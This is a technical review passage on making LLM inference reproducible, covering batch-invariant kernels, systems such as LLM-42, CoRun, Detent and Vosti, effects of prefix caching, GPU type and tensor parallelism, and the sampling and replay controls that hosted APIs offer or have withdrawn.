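Batch-invariant kernels apply to a whole batch, so one request that needs a deterministic answer slows down all the others. In a test by Gond and colleagues, one of 11 requests needed a deterministic answer, so the server had to use SGLang's batch-invariant kernels for all 11, and output fell by 56%, from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

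Their alternative, LLM-42, lets users request determinism for individual prompts. The server generates tokens with fast, ordinary kernels, then checks the tokens for those requests in a pass that always has the same shape. Most kernels add numbers in the same order for a given shape, so this pass gives repeatable results.

Suppose the server has confirmed the token "The" and fast decoding proposes "cat sat down" to follow it. The checking pass reads all four tokens at once and predicts the token after each. If it predicts "cat", "sat" and "down", the server accepts all three, plus the token predicted to follow "down". If it predicts "cat" but then "slept", the server keeps "cat slept", discards "sat down" and continues from there. Each check therefore confirms at least one new token.

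The server also replaces the stored keys and values for these tokens with those from the checking pass. It does this because the fast version may round slightly differently even when the tokens match, which could change a later token.

Checking tokens is more efficient than generating them because the server already has the proposed tokens and can process them in parallel. Checking longer stretches is more efficient still, but a mismatch then wastes more work. The overhead from regenerating tokens was 7% with 32 tokens per check and 46% with 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests in one pass, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

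When one of 11 requests was deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, only 2% less than the ordinary server. But each check briefly pauses every request on the server, and the prototype can't reuse a prefix cache between requests or between turns of a conversation.

LLM-42 does less well when many requests need determinism. When every request was deterministic, Gond and colleagues still found it faster than SGLang's mode in seven of eight throughput tests, but *CoRun* found it slower than vLLM's mode. *CoRun* also reports that the checks rejected 18% of generated tokens for Qwen3-8B, 24% for Qwen3-32B and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, so expert swaps may explain its high rate.

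Chu and colleagues' MarginGate reduces checking by triggering it only when the margin is below a threshold. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that it made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's outputs repeatable by checking about 19% of decode steps. The method works only if the threshold is above the largest margin at which rounding can change which token is chosen.

### Padding every batch to the same shape

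CoRun, the system in the paper of the same name, avoids checks by making every decode batch the same shape. It can then use fast kernels that are position-invariant but not batch-invariant. The paper gives a formula for position invariance. If X is a batch of *n* requests and F_n(X) is the list of their results, a kernel is position-invariant if

F_n(PX) = P F_n(X)

for every way *P* of reordering the batch. So if the requests swap places, their results swap places too but don't otherwise change. This formula says nothing about replacing one neighbor with another. CoRun therefore also assumes that the contents of other requests never enter a request's calculation, which a model with capacity limits on its experts would violate.

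The server processes each prompt alone, so other prompts can't affect the shape of its computation. During decode, it pads the batch with dummy tokens to a fixed size, such as 256. It also turns off Split-KV during decode and adds results from several GPUs in a fixed order, because the usual methods for these steps aren't even position-invariant.

The proof that this works goes token by token. After prefill, a request has the same stored keys and values in every run. If two runs agree before a decode step, they produce the same logits because the shape is the same in both. They then choose the same token and store the same new keys and values, so they also agree before the next step.

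The researchers tested CoRun on 32 prompts per model, running each prompt alone and in a batch, with answers limited to eight tokens. Token flips often appear much later in an answer, but the test also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which makes it more sensitive than comparing text.

CoRun had 15% to 324% higher throughput than vLLM's mode on three large models. It works best when the server is busy, since dummy tokens otherwise waste most of the computation. With only one active request, padding to more than 64 places made it slower than vLLM's mode. Prompts also have to wait for one another. In a test with 300 requests based on real traffic, CoRun spent the first 30 seconds only reading prompts. It is therefore better suited to large evaluations than to chat services.

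### Fixing the choice of kernel

Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, relies on the fact that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once the server has chosen them. The batch affects the result because the server uses it to choose a kernel and its settings. Detent analyzes the code that makes these choices and replaces as few batch-dependent values as possible with constants. Three constants were enough for attention in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A tuning program then takes 10 to 19 minutes to find constants that make the kernels run fast for the expected traffic.

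Tuned this way, Detent gave repeatable answers under different loads and took 4% to 17% more time per output token than standard SGLang and vLLM. In the load test mentioned earlier, standard SGLang's text changed on 790 of the 1,319 math problems, and its answer changed on 33. The text didn't change on any problem with SGLang's deterministic mode, or with Detent when its constants kept the order of addition the same.

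Retuning can change the answers, so a researcher who wants an exact rerun would need to save the constants along with the prompt. But keeping old constants when traffic changes can slow serving. In the worst case, constants tuned for one kind of traffic made another kind take 4.17 times as long per token.

### Kernels written by AI agents

These designs all depend on how kernels add numbers, and engineers increasingly use AI agents to write faster kernels. The usual tests for agent-written kernels check speed and whether the output is close enough to a reference, so a kernel can pass them without being batch-invariant.

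In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 131 published kernels that agents had written. Batch invariance was a meaningful requirement for 83 of them, and 19 of those (23%) lacked it. In one attention kernel, the number of pieces the work was split into depended on the number of requests in the batch. For long texts, its formula gives 17 pieces with four requests and 9 with eight.

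The researchers then added two checks to three kernel-writing agents. One analyzes the code for settings that depend on the batch, and the other runs the same input in different batches and checks whether the outputs match bit for bit. When a kernel fails, the agent gets an explanation and can try again. The share of correct kernels with no detected violation rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their average speedup.

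In a separate test on 200 kernels, running them caught only 55% of the violations, while analyzing the code caught 83%. Together, the two checks caught 92%. Running a kernel can miss a problem that appears only at certain shapes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw a similar dependence on shape in a whole model. Batch size had no effect on the margins with texts of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the margin at more than half of the positions. An operator who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the server was batch-invariant.

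### Training for wider margins

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried changing the model instead of the server. They fine-tuned small models with an extra penalty for narrow margins:

loss = usual loss + λ · max(0, m − margin),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and *m* is the target margin. The penalty is zero once the margin reaches *m*. They set *m* to twice the size of a rare, large rounding difference, because the leading logit might fall by that amount while the runner-up rises by the same amount.

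On math problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way had 35% fewer token flips than one fine-tuned without the penalty. The share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller target margins reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer flips. The benefit didn't extend to programming problems.

The method makes flips less common but can't eliminate them, because the rounding differences stay the same and some margins remain narrow. It also changes the weights, so it wouldn't help someone trying to reproduce a behavior of the original model.

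### Who pays, and whether customers can buy it

The approaches differ in what they guarantee and in who bears the cost:

| Approach | What it guarantees | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's and vLLM's modes | Answers that don't depend on the batch, for every request (with SGLang's exception for mixed sampling) | Everyone on the server |
| Checking and rolling back | The same, for requests that ask for it | Mostly those requests, though checks pause the others |
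| Padding to one shape | The same, for every request, as long as the padded size stays fixed | Everyone, especially when the server is quiet |
| Fixing the choice of kernel | The same, for every request, until the operator retunes | Everyone, but only slightly if the tuning fits the traffic |
| Training for wider margins | Nothing, only fewer flips | Everyone who uses the model, through lower accuracy |

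Xin and colleagues found that Detent can be faster than checking and rolling back even when few customers need exact reruns, although checking and rolling back lets the other customers' requests run at nearly full speed. With only 2% of requests deterministic, their version of LLM-42 had a median latency 15% to 20% higher than Detent's, which made every request deterministic. In tests where all the requests were available from the start, LLM-42 was sometimes faster, by up to 2.6%.

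No major provider appears to offer customers a deterministic mode for its general-purpose models, but the evidence is thin. The most direct source is a personal blog post, tianpan.co's *the deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), which reports that none had done so by June. Gond and colleagues wrote in January that deterministic inference was mostly limited to debugging and verification.

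The blog post attributes this to the engineering work and to a slowdown of about 60%. That figure comes from the first version of the kernels, so the slowdown is a weaker reason now. A provider could also limit the slowdown to customers who want deterministic output by running separate servers for them, although dividing the traffic would make batches smaller and less efficient. For now, researchers who want one of these modes generally have to run an open model on hardware they control.

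## 2026: variation that batch-invariant kernels do not remove

Batch-invariant kernels stop other requests in a batch from changing an answer. But a server may also split a long prompt, reuse stored keys and values, or divide the model among GPUs. Whether and how it does these things can change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Several groups have since measured how much variation this causes.

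### A definition for the whole server

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define deterministic inference for a whole serving system. They start from a fixed configuration, meaning the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect the numbers. Take any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler. If ℓ(t) is the list of logits at output position *t* for one request and ℓ′(t) the list for the other, the system is deterministic if

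ℓ(t) = ℓ′(t), bit for bit, at every position t that both requests reach.

The chosen tokens must match too. If one request stops early, only the shared part has to agree.

The definition doesn't require the answers to be correct. A server that always returned zeros as logits and picked the first token in the vocabulary would satisfy it. The definition also doesn't compare different configurations, so two deterministic servers can still give different answers. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) treats such differences between deterministic implementations as a separate problem.

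### Four tests of the special modes

Qin and colleagues turned the definition into four tests. Each computes the logits for the same text in two ways and checks whether every bit matches.

| Test | What differs between the two computations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Batch composition | The prompt runs alone or in a batch of 2, 4 or 8, in various orders | 296 |
| Prompt chunking | The server reads the prompt in one pass or in chunks of at most 64 to 1,024 tokens | 90 |
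| Prefill against decode | One server writes an answer token by token, and another reads the prompt and the answer so far in prefill | 384 |
| Prefix reuse | The server computes the whole prompt or reuses results that an earlier request stored | 14 |

Real servers also switch between the two phases, as in the third test. For example, a server that runs short of memory may discard the keys and values of a half-written answer and later recompute them in prefill.

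The researchers ran these tests on vLLM and SGLang, in standard and deterministic modes, on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They tried each deterministic mode with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and one written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. The table shows how many comparisons matched.

| Model, mode and attention kernel | Batch (of 296) | Chunking (of 90) | Prefill against decode (of 384) | Prefix reuse (of 14) |
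|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard vLLM | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode, either kernel | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang's mode, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang's mode, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B, standard vLLM | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, vLLM's mode, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 4B, vLLM's mode, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
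| Gemma 3 4B, SGLang's mode, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SGLang's mode, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

On Llama, vLLM's mode passed every test. On Gemma, both programs' modes failed some comparisons in every test, including the test of batch composition, whose effect on outputs they are designed to remove.

The test is much stricter than comparing text. One different bit in one logit counts as a mismatch, even though most such differences wouldn't change which token is chosen. Qin and colleagues also say that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, because a mode may not be meant to cover every case they tested.

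They traced some of the failures to specific kernels. Many of Gemma's layers use local attention, in which a token can use information only from a window of recent tokens. The length of the longest text in the batch determines whether FlashAttention 3 checks for older tokens to exclude, and this also changes how it divides up the work. A short prompt can therefore get different rounding when a long one joins the batch.

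In SGLang, the Triton kernels for prefill and decode use different algorithms, which explains why only 3 of 384 comparisons matched for either model.

The problem in vLLM's Triton kernel is subtler. To keep numbers small, an attention kernel subtracts the largest score so far, *m*, before it applies the exponential function. The weight of token *j* with score *s*(*j*) is

exp(s(j) − m) / Σ exp(s(k) − m).

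In exact arithmetic, *m* cancels out, but in floating point it affects rounding. Splitting a prompt at different points can make the kernel process a fully masked block of tokens. The block adds nothing to the sum, but it can change *m* from its starting value of −∞ to zero, which makes later terms round differently.

These explanations cover only some of the mismatches. Researchers should test a deterministic mode on the exact model and attention kernel their experiment will use, because a mode that passes on Llama may still fail on Gemma.

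### How Vosti gets its guarantee

Vosti is also the name of the serving program that Qin and colleagues built to satisfy their definition. It can still batch requests, split prompts and reuse stored results, but these must not change the sequence of floating-point operations for a given position in a text. At startup, it fixes its kernels and their settings for the model and the hardware. If a setting is missing, it stops with an error instead of searching for a fast one.

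The proof rests on a condition that holds after every step of the server. For each position *p* of a text, counting from zero,

stored(p) = fresh(W, tokens 0 to p),

where W is the configuration, the left side is the keys and values in the cache, and the right side is what the server would get by computing the same text with an empty cache. If this holds before a step, the step produces the same logits as a computation from scratch, and the new keys and values satisfy the condition too. Two requests with the same prompt therefore get the same first logits. They choose the same first token, so their texts still match at the next step, and the argument repeats.

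Vosti preserves the condition by reusing stored results only if every earlier token is identical. Many servers find reusable text by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the tokens. Vosti uses hashes to find candidates and then compares the actual tokens, so two different texts with the same hash can't cause an error.

A separate program compares two runs of a kernel, such as one with a token alone and one with that token in a batch, and proves that both apply the same operations to the token in the same order. Vosti's attention kernel may visit extra blocks in one of the runs, but it leaves its running totals unchanged if the token cannot attend to anything in that block. This avoids the problem in vLLM's kernel.

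The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU carry out the kernels faithfully, that its own translation and checking tools are correct, and that no infinite or undefined numbers appear in attention. Vosti doesn't check for such numbers while it runs. It works only on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models. Within those limits, Vosti matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models, which supports the assumptions.

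Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it processed prompts more slowly. In a simulated workload of long agent sessions, it was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the standard modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

### Stored results from earlier requests

Prefix caching lets a server reuse the keys and values from an earlier request that began with the same text. Most serving programs turn it on by default. It helps AI agents in particular, because an agent typically resends the whole conversation at each step.

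Patodiya measured its effect on exact reruns in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026). The main test used 80 episodes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by calling simulated software tools. Each episode took about ten requests. Patodiya sent the requests at temperature zero and one at a time, so no other request could affect the batch.

With prefix caching off, Patodiya ran all 80 episodes twice in each of ten configurations, covering three models and two serving programs, vLLM and llama.cpp (which is popular for running models on personal computers). None of the 800 repeated episodes differed from the first run in any token or reported probability.

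Turning caching on changed many episodes. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp. People often compress, or quantize, a model's weights to save memory, and the rows differ in how many bits store each weight. An episode counts as changed if any token or the number of requests differed from the run without caching.

| Weights | Episodes changed, first experiment | Episodes changed, average over ten random orders | Median change in the margin |
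|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.2% | 37.4% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 61.3% | 59.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 75.0% | 82.5% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.5% | 77.1% | 0.14 |

The likely cause is again the order of addition. When an agent resends a conversation, the conversation includes text the model wrote earlier. With caching, the server still has the keys and values it computed for this text one token at a time during decode. Without caching, it computes them again in prefill, many tokens at once. For quantized weights on the GPU that Patodiya used, llama.cpp has one kernel for up to eight tokens and another for more.

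A small effect per request becomes a large one over an episode. With 16-bit weights, caching changed only 3.5% of answers to single math questions. At that rate, about 30% of ten-request episodes would change (1 − 0.965^10). The measured figure was 37%.

Patodiya's measurements suggest that quantization increases the number of changes by making the numerical differences larger rather than by producing more near-ties. About 0.6% of positions had a margin below 0.1 with either 16-bit or 4-bit weights, but the typical change in the margin was nearly six times as large with 4-bit weights. When Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and used the ordinary 16-bit kernels, only 33.4% of episodes changed. So the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for quantized weights causes most of the increase, and other programs may behave differently.

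### Repeatable for the server, but not for the user

Caching, like batching, makes the answer depend on more than the request, without making the server random. Patodiya tested this by putting the cache into a known state before each of 100 math questions, in three separate sessions. For each question, the answers with caching all matched one another, as did the answers without it. But with 4-bit weights, the answers with caching differed from those without it on 43 questions.

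A user usually can't see or set the state of the cache, which depends on what the server processed earlier. Llama.cpp also has a second cache, which stores whole conversations and reuses one that resembles the new request. With this second cache at its default setting, 31 of 80 episodes differed between two runs on the same server. With it turned off, only the first episode differed, because it began with an empty cache in the first run and with data left over from that run in the second.

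The changes didn't measurably raise or lower accuracy on grade-school math problems. In 1,300 comparisons, caching turned 13 wrong answers into right ones and 7 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain was 0.46 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 1.15, so the true effect could be zero. Patodiya couldn't draw a similar conclusion about the agent tasks, because these small models solved too few of them.

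Patodiya's first scoring program marked correct answers wrong when they were in unexpected formats, which roughly quadrupled the number of apparent changes between right and wrong.

A researcher who runs a model locally can avoid the problem by turning prefix caching off, but this tripled the average time per request in Patodiya's test, from 0.29 to 0.87 seconds. A faster option is to turn off only llama.cpp's second cache, restart the server before each run and send the same requests in the same order. Requests then took 0.31 seconds on average. This lets a researcher repeat a whole experiment, but not rerun the 500th request alone and expect the same answer. That requires kernels that give the same bits with and without stored results, as vLLM's mode did for Llama in Qin and colleagues' tests.

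### Different GPU models

The deterministic modes don't make different GPU models agree, because they only remove the influence of the batch on each one.

Cooper and colleagues compared three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100, using three models on four benchmarks. With ordinary bfloat16 arithmetic, the output text differed on at least one GPU for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, with a median of about 85%. Changing the GPU had a much larger effect than changing the batch on a single GPU, which altered at most about 25% of texts between runs.

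Different GPU models give different results for two reasons. Software libraries choose different kernels for each GPU, and tensor cores add numbers in ways that vary between chip generations and that NVIDIA doesn't document. Kernel choice can vary even on one machine, because some programs time several kernel settings and keep the fastest. Cooper's group ran such a search on all three GPUs and found the same fastest setting for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the fastest setting changed for one shape, because two settings were almost equally fast.

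Their solution, ReproFuse, avoids tensor cores for the model's main matrix multiplications. It converts 16-bit weights to 32 bits inside the chip and uses ordinary multiply-and-add instructions. An international standard specifies the results of these instructions to the last bit. The order of addition depends only on the shape of the matrices. In the researchers' tests, these multiplications gave bit-for-bit identical results on all three GPUs.

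With ReproFuse, the texts matched across GPUs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other, the text differed for one problem out of more than a thousand, but the final answer was the same. The difference arose because ReproFuse doesn't replace the attention kernel, which gave slightly different numbers on the H100 and produced an exact tie between two tokens. LayerCast, which allows different 32-bit kernels on different GPUs, left differences in up to 0.51% of problems and was slower.

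In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) included an AMD chip, the MI300X, along with the A100 and H100. They gave five models 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems and counted how often the answer differed from a 32-bit reference run on an H100. The rate was 8% to 17% in bfloat16, 4% to 6% in float16 and at most 0.01% in 32-bit arithmetic. Because answers were compared with the reference, these rates don't measure how often two of the chips would give different answers.

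Full 32-bit arithmetic made each token take 4.2 to 13.1 times as long as in bfloat16. Zhu and colleagues got most of the benefit with less slowdown by splitting each number into a main part and a small remainder, multiplying both with fast 16-bit hardware and adding the results. This cut the rate of changed answers to 0.1% or less, and each token took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as in bfloat16. Like LayerCast, the method makes changes rare but does not guarantee an exact rerun.

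### Different numbers of GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, and the number of GPUs can change the answer even if they are all the same type. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. Under tensor parallelism, a common way to share the work, each GPU holds a piece of every weight matrix.

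Some matrices are split so that each GPU computes different outputs, which doesn't affect any sum. Others are split so that each GPU computes part of every output. If X is the input, W the weight matrix and C the number of GPUs, the result is

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C,

where GPU *i* computes the product XᵢWᵢ. Changing C changes where each sum breaks, just as a different number of cores does within one GPU. Pipeline parallelism, which puts whole layers on different GPUs, doesn't have this problem.

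The researchers ran competition math problems under 12 configurations, combining 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They sampled with fixed seeds rather than at temperature zero. For Qwen3-8B, standard kernels gave 12 different texts per problem, one for every configuration. Batch-invariant kernels reduced this to an average of 7.87.

That figure is close to 8, the sum of two texts from the runs with one or two GPUs and up to six from the runs with four or eight. With one or two GPUs, the kernels worked as intended, so all three batch sizes gave the same text for each number of GPUs. With four or eight, the step that adds results across GPUs still depended on the batch, so each number of GPUs could give three texts.

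Zhang's group fixed this by making every sum follow the same tree. For eight partial results, it is

((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈)).

One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can each compute one half, or four can each compute one pair. The brackets stay in the same place, so the rounding is the same. With these kernels, all 12 configurations gave the same text. On four GPUs, the complete system took 22% to 63% longer than standard inference, and batch-invariant kernels accounted for roughly half of the increase.

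### When an identical run still differs

In all these cases, something about the computation changed between runs. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, found that outputs can differ even without an apparent change. They ran one prompt by itself on an H100 at temperature zero and got two or three different texts in four runs. At the 280th token, one logit fell between runs from 24.625 to 24.5, a single rounding step in bfloat16, so a different token had the highest logit.

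The variation disappeared when they turned off the attention kernel from cuDNN, an NVIDIA library that their software used by default. They didn't establish what happens inside the kernel, but thread timing is a plausible cause. The variation is an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's rule that a forward pass repeats exactly on the same input, and a researcher can detect it only by running the same request several times.

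### What must be equal for an exact rerun

The safest method for someone with their own hardware is to send one request at a time, on the same machine, with prefix caching off. Running requests in batches is possible too, but then more has to stay the same. *CoRun*, for example, guarantees matching outputs only for the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs. Together with the experiments above, this gives the following list:

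- The input tokens, including anything the chat template adds, such as today's date.
- The weights and their number format. Even converting 4-bit weights back to 16 bits changed 62 of Patodiya's 80 episodes.
- The sampling settings and, above temperature zero, the seed and the way the software assigns random numbers to each request.
- The GPU model and the number of GPUs that share each layer.
- The versions of the serving program and its libraries. Patodiya got identical results on a second machine with a newer GPU driver, but nothing guarantees this in general.
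- The kernels and their settings, including the attention kernel. Any automatic search for fast settings should be off, or its results saved and reused.
- The shape of the batch, unless a test with the same model shows that it has no effect. BlockLock, for instance, fixes the batch size and pads prompts to set lengths, which added less than 1% to the running time of ordinary PyTorch batching.
- The points at which the server cuts long prompts.
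- The state of every cache at the start, and the order of all requests after that, unless prefix caching is off.
- Kernels that give the same bits when they repeat the same work. Comparing logits or token probabilities over several runs is a better check than comparing text, because it also reveals differences too small to flip a token.

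## 2023 to 2026: what hosted APIs let a researcher hold fixed

Most researchers use commercial models through an API, the interface that lets programs send requests to a company's servers. They can repeat the prompt and request the same model snapshot if the provider hasn't retired it, but the provider controls almost everything else on that list. Since 2023, providers have added a few controls and withdrawn others.

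### OpenAI's seed and system fingerprint

OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced two features for developers who wanted repeatable outputs. The first is a seed for random sampling, which developers can choose and send with a request. The second is the system fingerprint, a short code returned with each answer that identifies the weights, infrastructure and other settings used to produce it. Developers can compare the fingerprints of two answers, but they can't request a particular fingerprint. OpenAI expected its own updates to change the fingerprint a few times a year.

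OpenAI said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all matched. In its demonstration, it asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, using temperature zero and the same seed each time. The fingerprint never changed, but the five answers included four different texts, from 72 to 113 tokens long.

OpenAI compared the seeded answers with five generated without a seed, which varied more, and credited the seed with the difference. But the unseeded answers were generated at temperature 0.7 and the seeded ones at temperature zero, where a seed has no effect, so the lower temperature probably explains the whole difference. OpenAI also wrote that changing a request's settings changes the fingerprint, yet both sets of answers had the same one.

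Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, promises less. Its *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that a higher limit on answer length generally increases it.

Microsoft's example is also a better test of the seed, because the temperature stays at 0.7 throughout. Without a seed, GPT-4o generated three different stories about the beginning of the universe. With a seed, two of the three were identical, and the other diverged in its third sentence. All the stories stopped at 50 tokens.

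A seed can fail in this way because it repeats the random draw but not the probabilities. In the simplest sampling method, the server assigns each token a slice of the range from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability, then draws a number and picks the token whose slice contains it. If the first token's slice runs from 0 to 0.640 and the draw is 0.6405, the server picks the second token. If rounding widens the first slice to 0.641, the server picks the first token on the same draw.

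OpenAI may be phasing out the seed parameter. Its developer guide, *Advanced usage*, still describes the seed and fingerprint as a way to get "(mostly)" deterministic outputs. But a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the Responses API has no seed and that the Chat Completions API marks it as deprecated.

Someone in the thread suggests setting top-p to one millionth. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, so a value this low leaves only the most likely token, as greedy decoding does. Rounding can still change which token that is.

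Cohere, another provider, still offers both a seed and temperature zero. It warns that updates to a model may invalidate a seed, but says that temperature zero always gives the same output. Its guide doesn't mention batch-invariant kernels or anything else that would ensure this, so researchers should test the claim before relying on it.

### How Anthropic withdrew temperature

Anthropic has gradually removed the temperature setting itself. The first step was small. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, tells developers to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. The restrictions then became much stricter, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record:

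| Date | Model or API version | Sampling settings it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| April 16, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Default values only |
| May 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Default values only |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Default values only |
| October 21 | API version 2026-10-21, with any model | None, even at their default values |

The sampling settings are temperature, top-p and top-k, which limits sampling to a fixed number of candidate tokens. The server rejects requests that break the rules for these settings. Claude Haiku 5.5, released on October 7, can also reject requests that include the settings.

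An API version is a set of rules for requests, separate from the choice of model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026), requests under the October version run at a temperature of 1.0. Developers who need another temperature can keep using the older version, 2023-06-01, with a model that allows it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is one such model, and Haiku 4.5 appears to be another. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 probably are too, since the restriction began with Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.5 also accepted a temperature, but Anthropic scheduled its retirement for November 30, 2026.

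Old scripts can fail even when the model hasn't changed. In August, Anthropic removed the three settings from the main functions of its Python API library. In October, it released another version that uses the new API rules by default. A researcher who wants to rerun an experiment at temperature zero should therefore also keep the old version of the library.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the settings instead of rejecting the request, so the researcher gets no warning. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that such a request will succeed but the settings will have no effect, and OpenRouter treats Opus 4.7 the same way. Someone who asked for temperature zero through OpenRouter could easily mistake ordinary random sampling for numerical variation.

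The difference is large. With random sampling, two independent draws from the same probabilities match with a chance equal to

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

For the toy agent whose four actions had probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, the chance that two runs pick the same action is 47%. If an answer had ten such positions and no other variation, two runs would be identical about once in 1,900 tries. By comparison, at temperature zero and a flip rate of 0.3% per token, about one 1,000-token answer in 20 would stay the same.

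### Limits on replaying a conversation

Some APIs allow prefilling, in which the developer writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there. This lets a researcher restart a recorded conversation just before an odd remark. Anthropic dropped prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 doesn't support it.

Another obstacle is hidden reasoning. Newer Claude models reason before they answer, but the API returns "thinking blocks" in which the text is missing or summarized. With Fable 5, the API never returns the raw reasoning, so if two runs first diverged there, a researcher can't find the token where it happened.

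Thinking blocks from Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. If a colleague at another institution sends the same conversation, the API removes the blocks before passing the conversation to the model. Anthropic notes that the request still succeeds, so the colleague would appear to have repeated it exactly even though the model received a different input.

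Since May 2026, Anthropic's API has let developers check where a prompt stopped matching the stored prefix from the previous turn. This shows why the server couldn't reuse stored results, but it doesn't let developers restore an earlier state of the cache.

### Changes behind an unchanged model

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software, and that he saw nowhere drift could happen (quoted in Willison, 2024).

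A fixed file rules out changes to the stored weights. But the provider can still install new kernels or a new compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip). It can also move requests to other chips, quantize the weights when it loads them, or change how it assigns requests to servers. Any of these can change the outputs under the same snapshot name.

Some changes are deliberate and public, such as the watermark Anthropic introduced in 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the choice between suitable words now depends on a secret key and the preceding few words instead of a random number, so someone with the key can check whether Claude probably wrote a text. In November, Anthropic added the watermark to older models, including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated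 content* warns that Sonnet 4.6 may not apply it reliably at non-default temperatures.

Anthropic saw no effect on the content, creativity or readability of the text. It doesn't say whether repeated answers to one prompt vary as much as before, which matters to anyone estimating how often a behavior occurs. If the key and the preceding words completely determined each choice, every run would follow the same path apart from rounding differences, but Anthropic doesn't promise this.

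### Three faults in the summer of 2025

Other changes are accidents. The best documented are three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, which Anthropic explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). Anthropic's system was more complicated than Clinton's, with Claude running on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, each with its own optimizations.

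| Fault | Models affected | Period | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, longer on some platforms | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted text from TPUs | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 | Not published |
| | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| Errors in selecting likely tokens | Haiku 3.5 | August 25 to September 4 | Not published |
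| | Probably Opus 3 | Until September 12 | Not published |

The misrouted requests went to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let Sonnet 4 read a million tokens at once. The postmortem doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among servers made misrouting much more common, and it peaked two days later. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

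The share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two researchers could therefore have tested the same model in the same week and received answers from differently configured servers.

The corrupted text came from a faulty setting on the TPU servers. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on September 2, after eight days.

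The token-selection fault dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes discarded the most likely token at temperature zero. So researchers could rely on greedy decoding to take the top token only if the server worked correctly.

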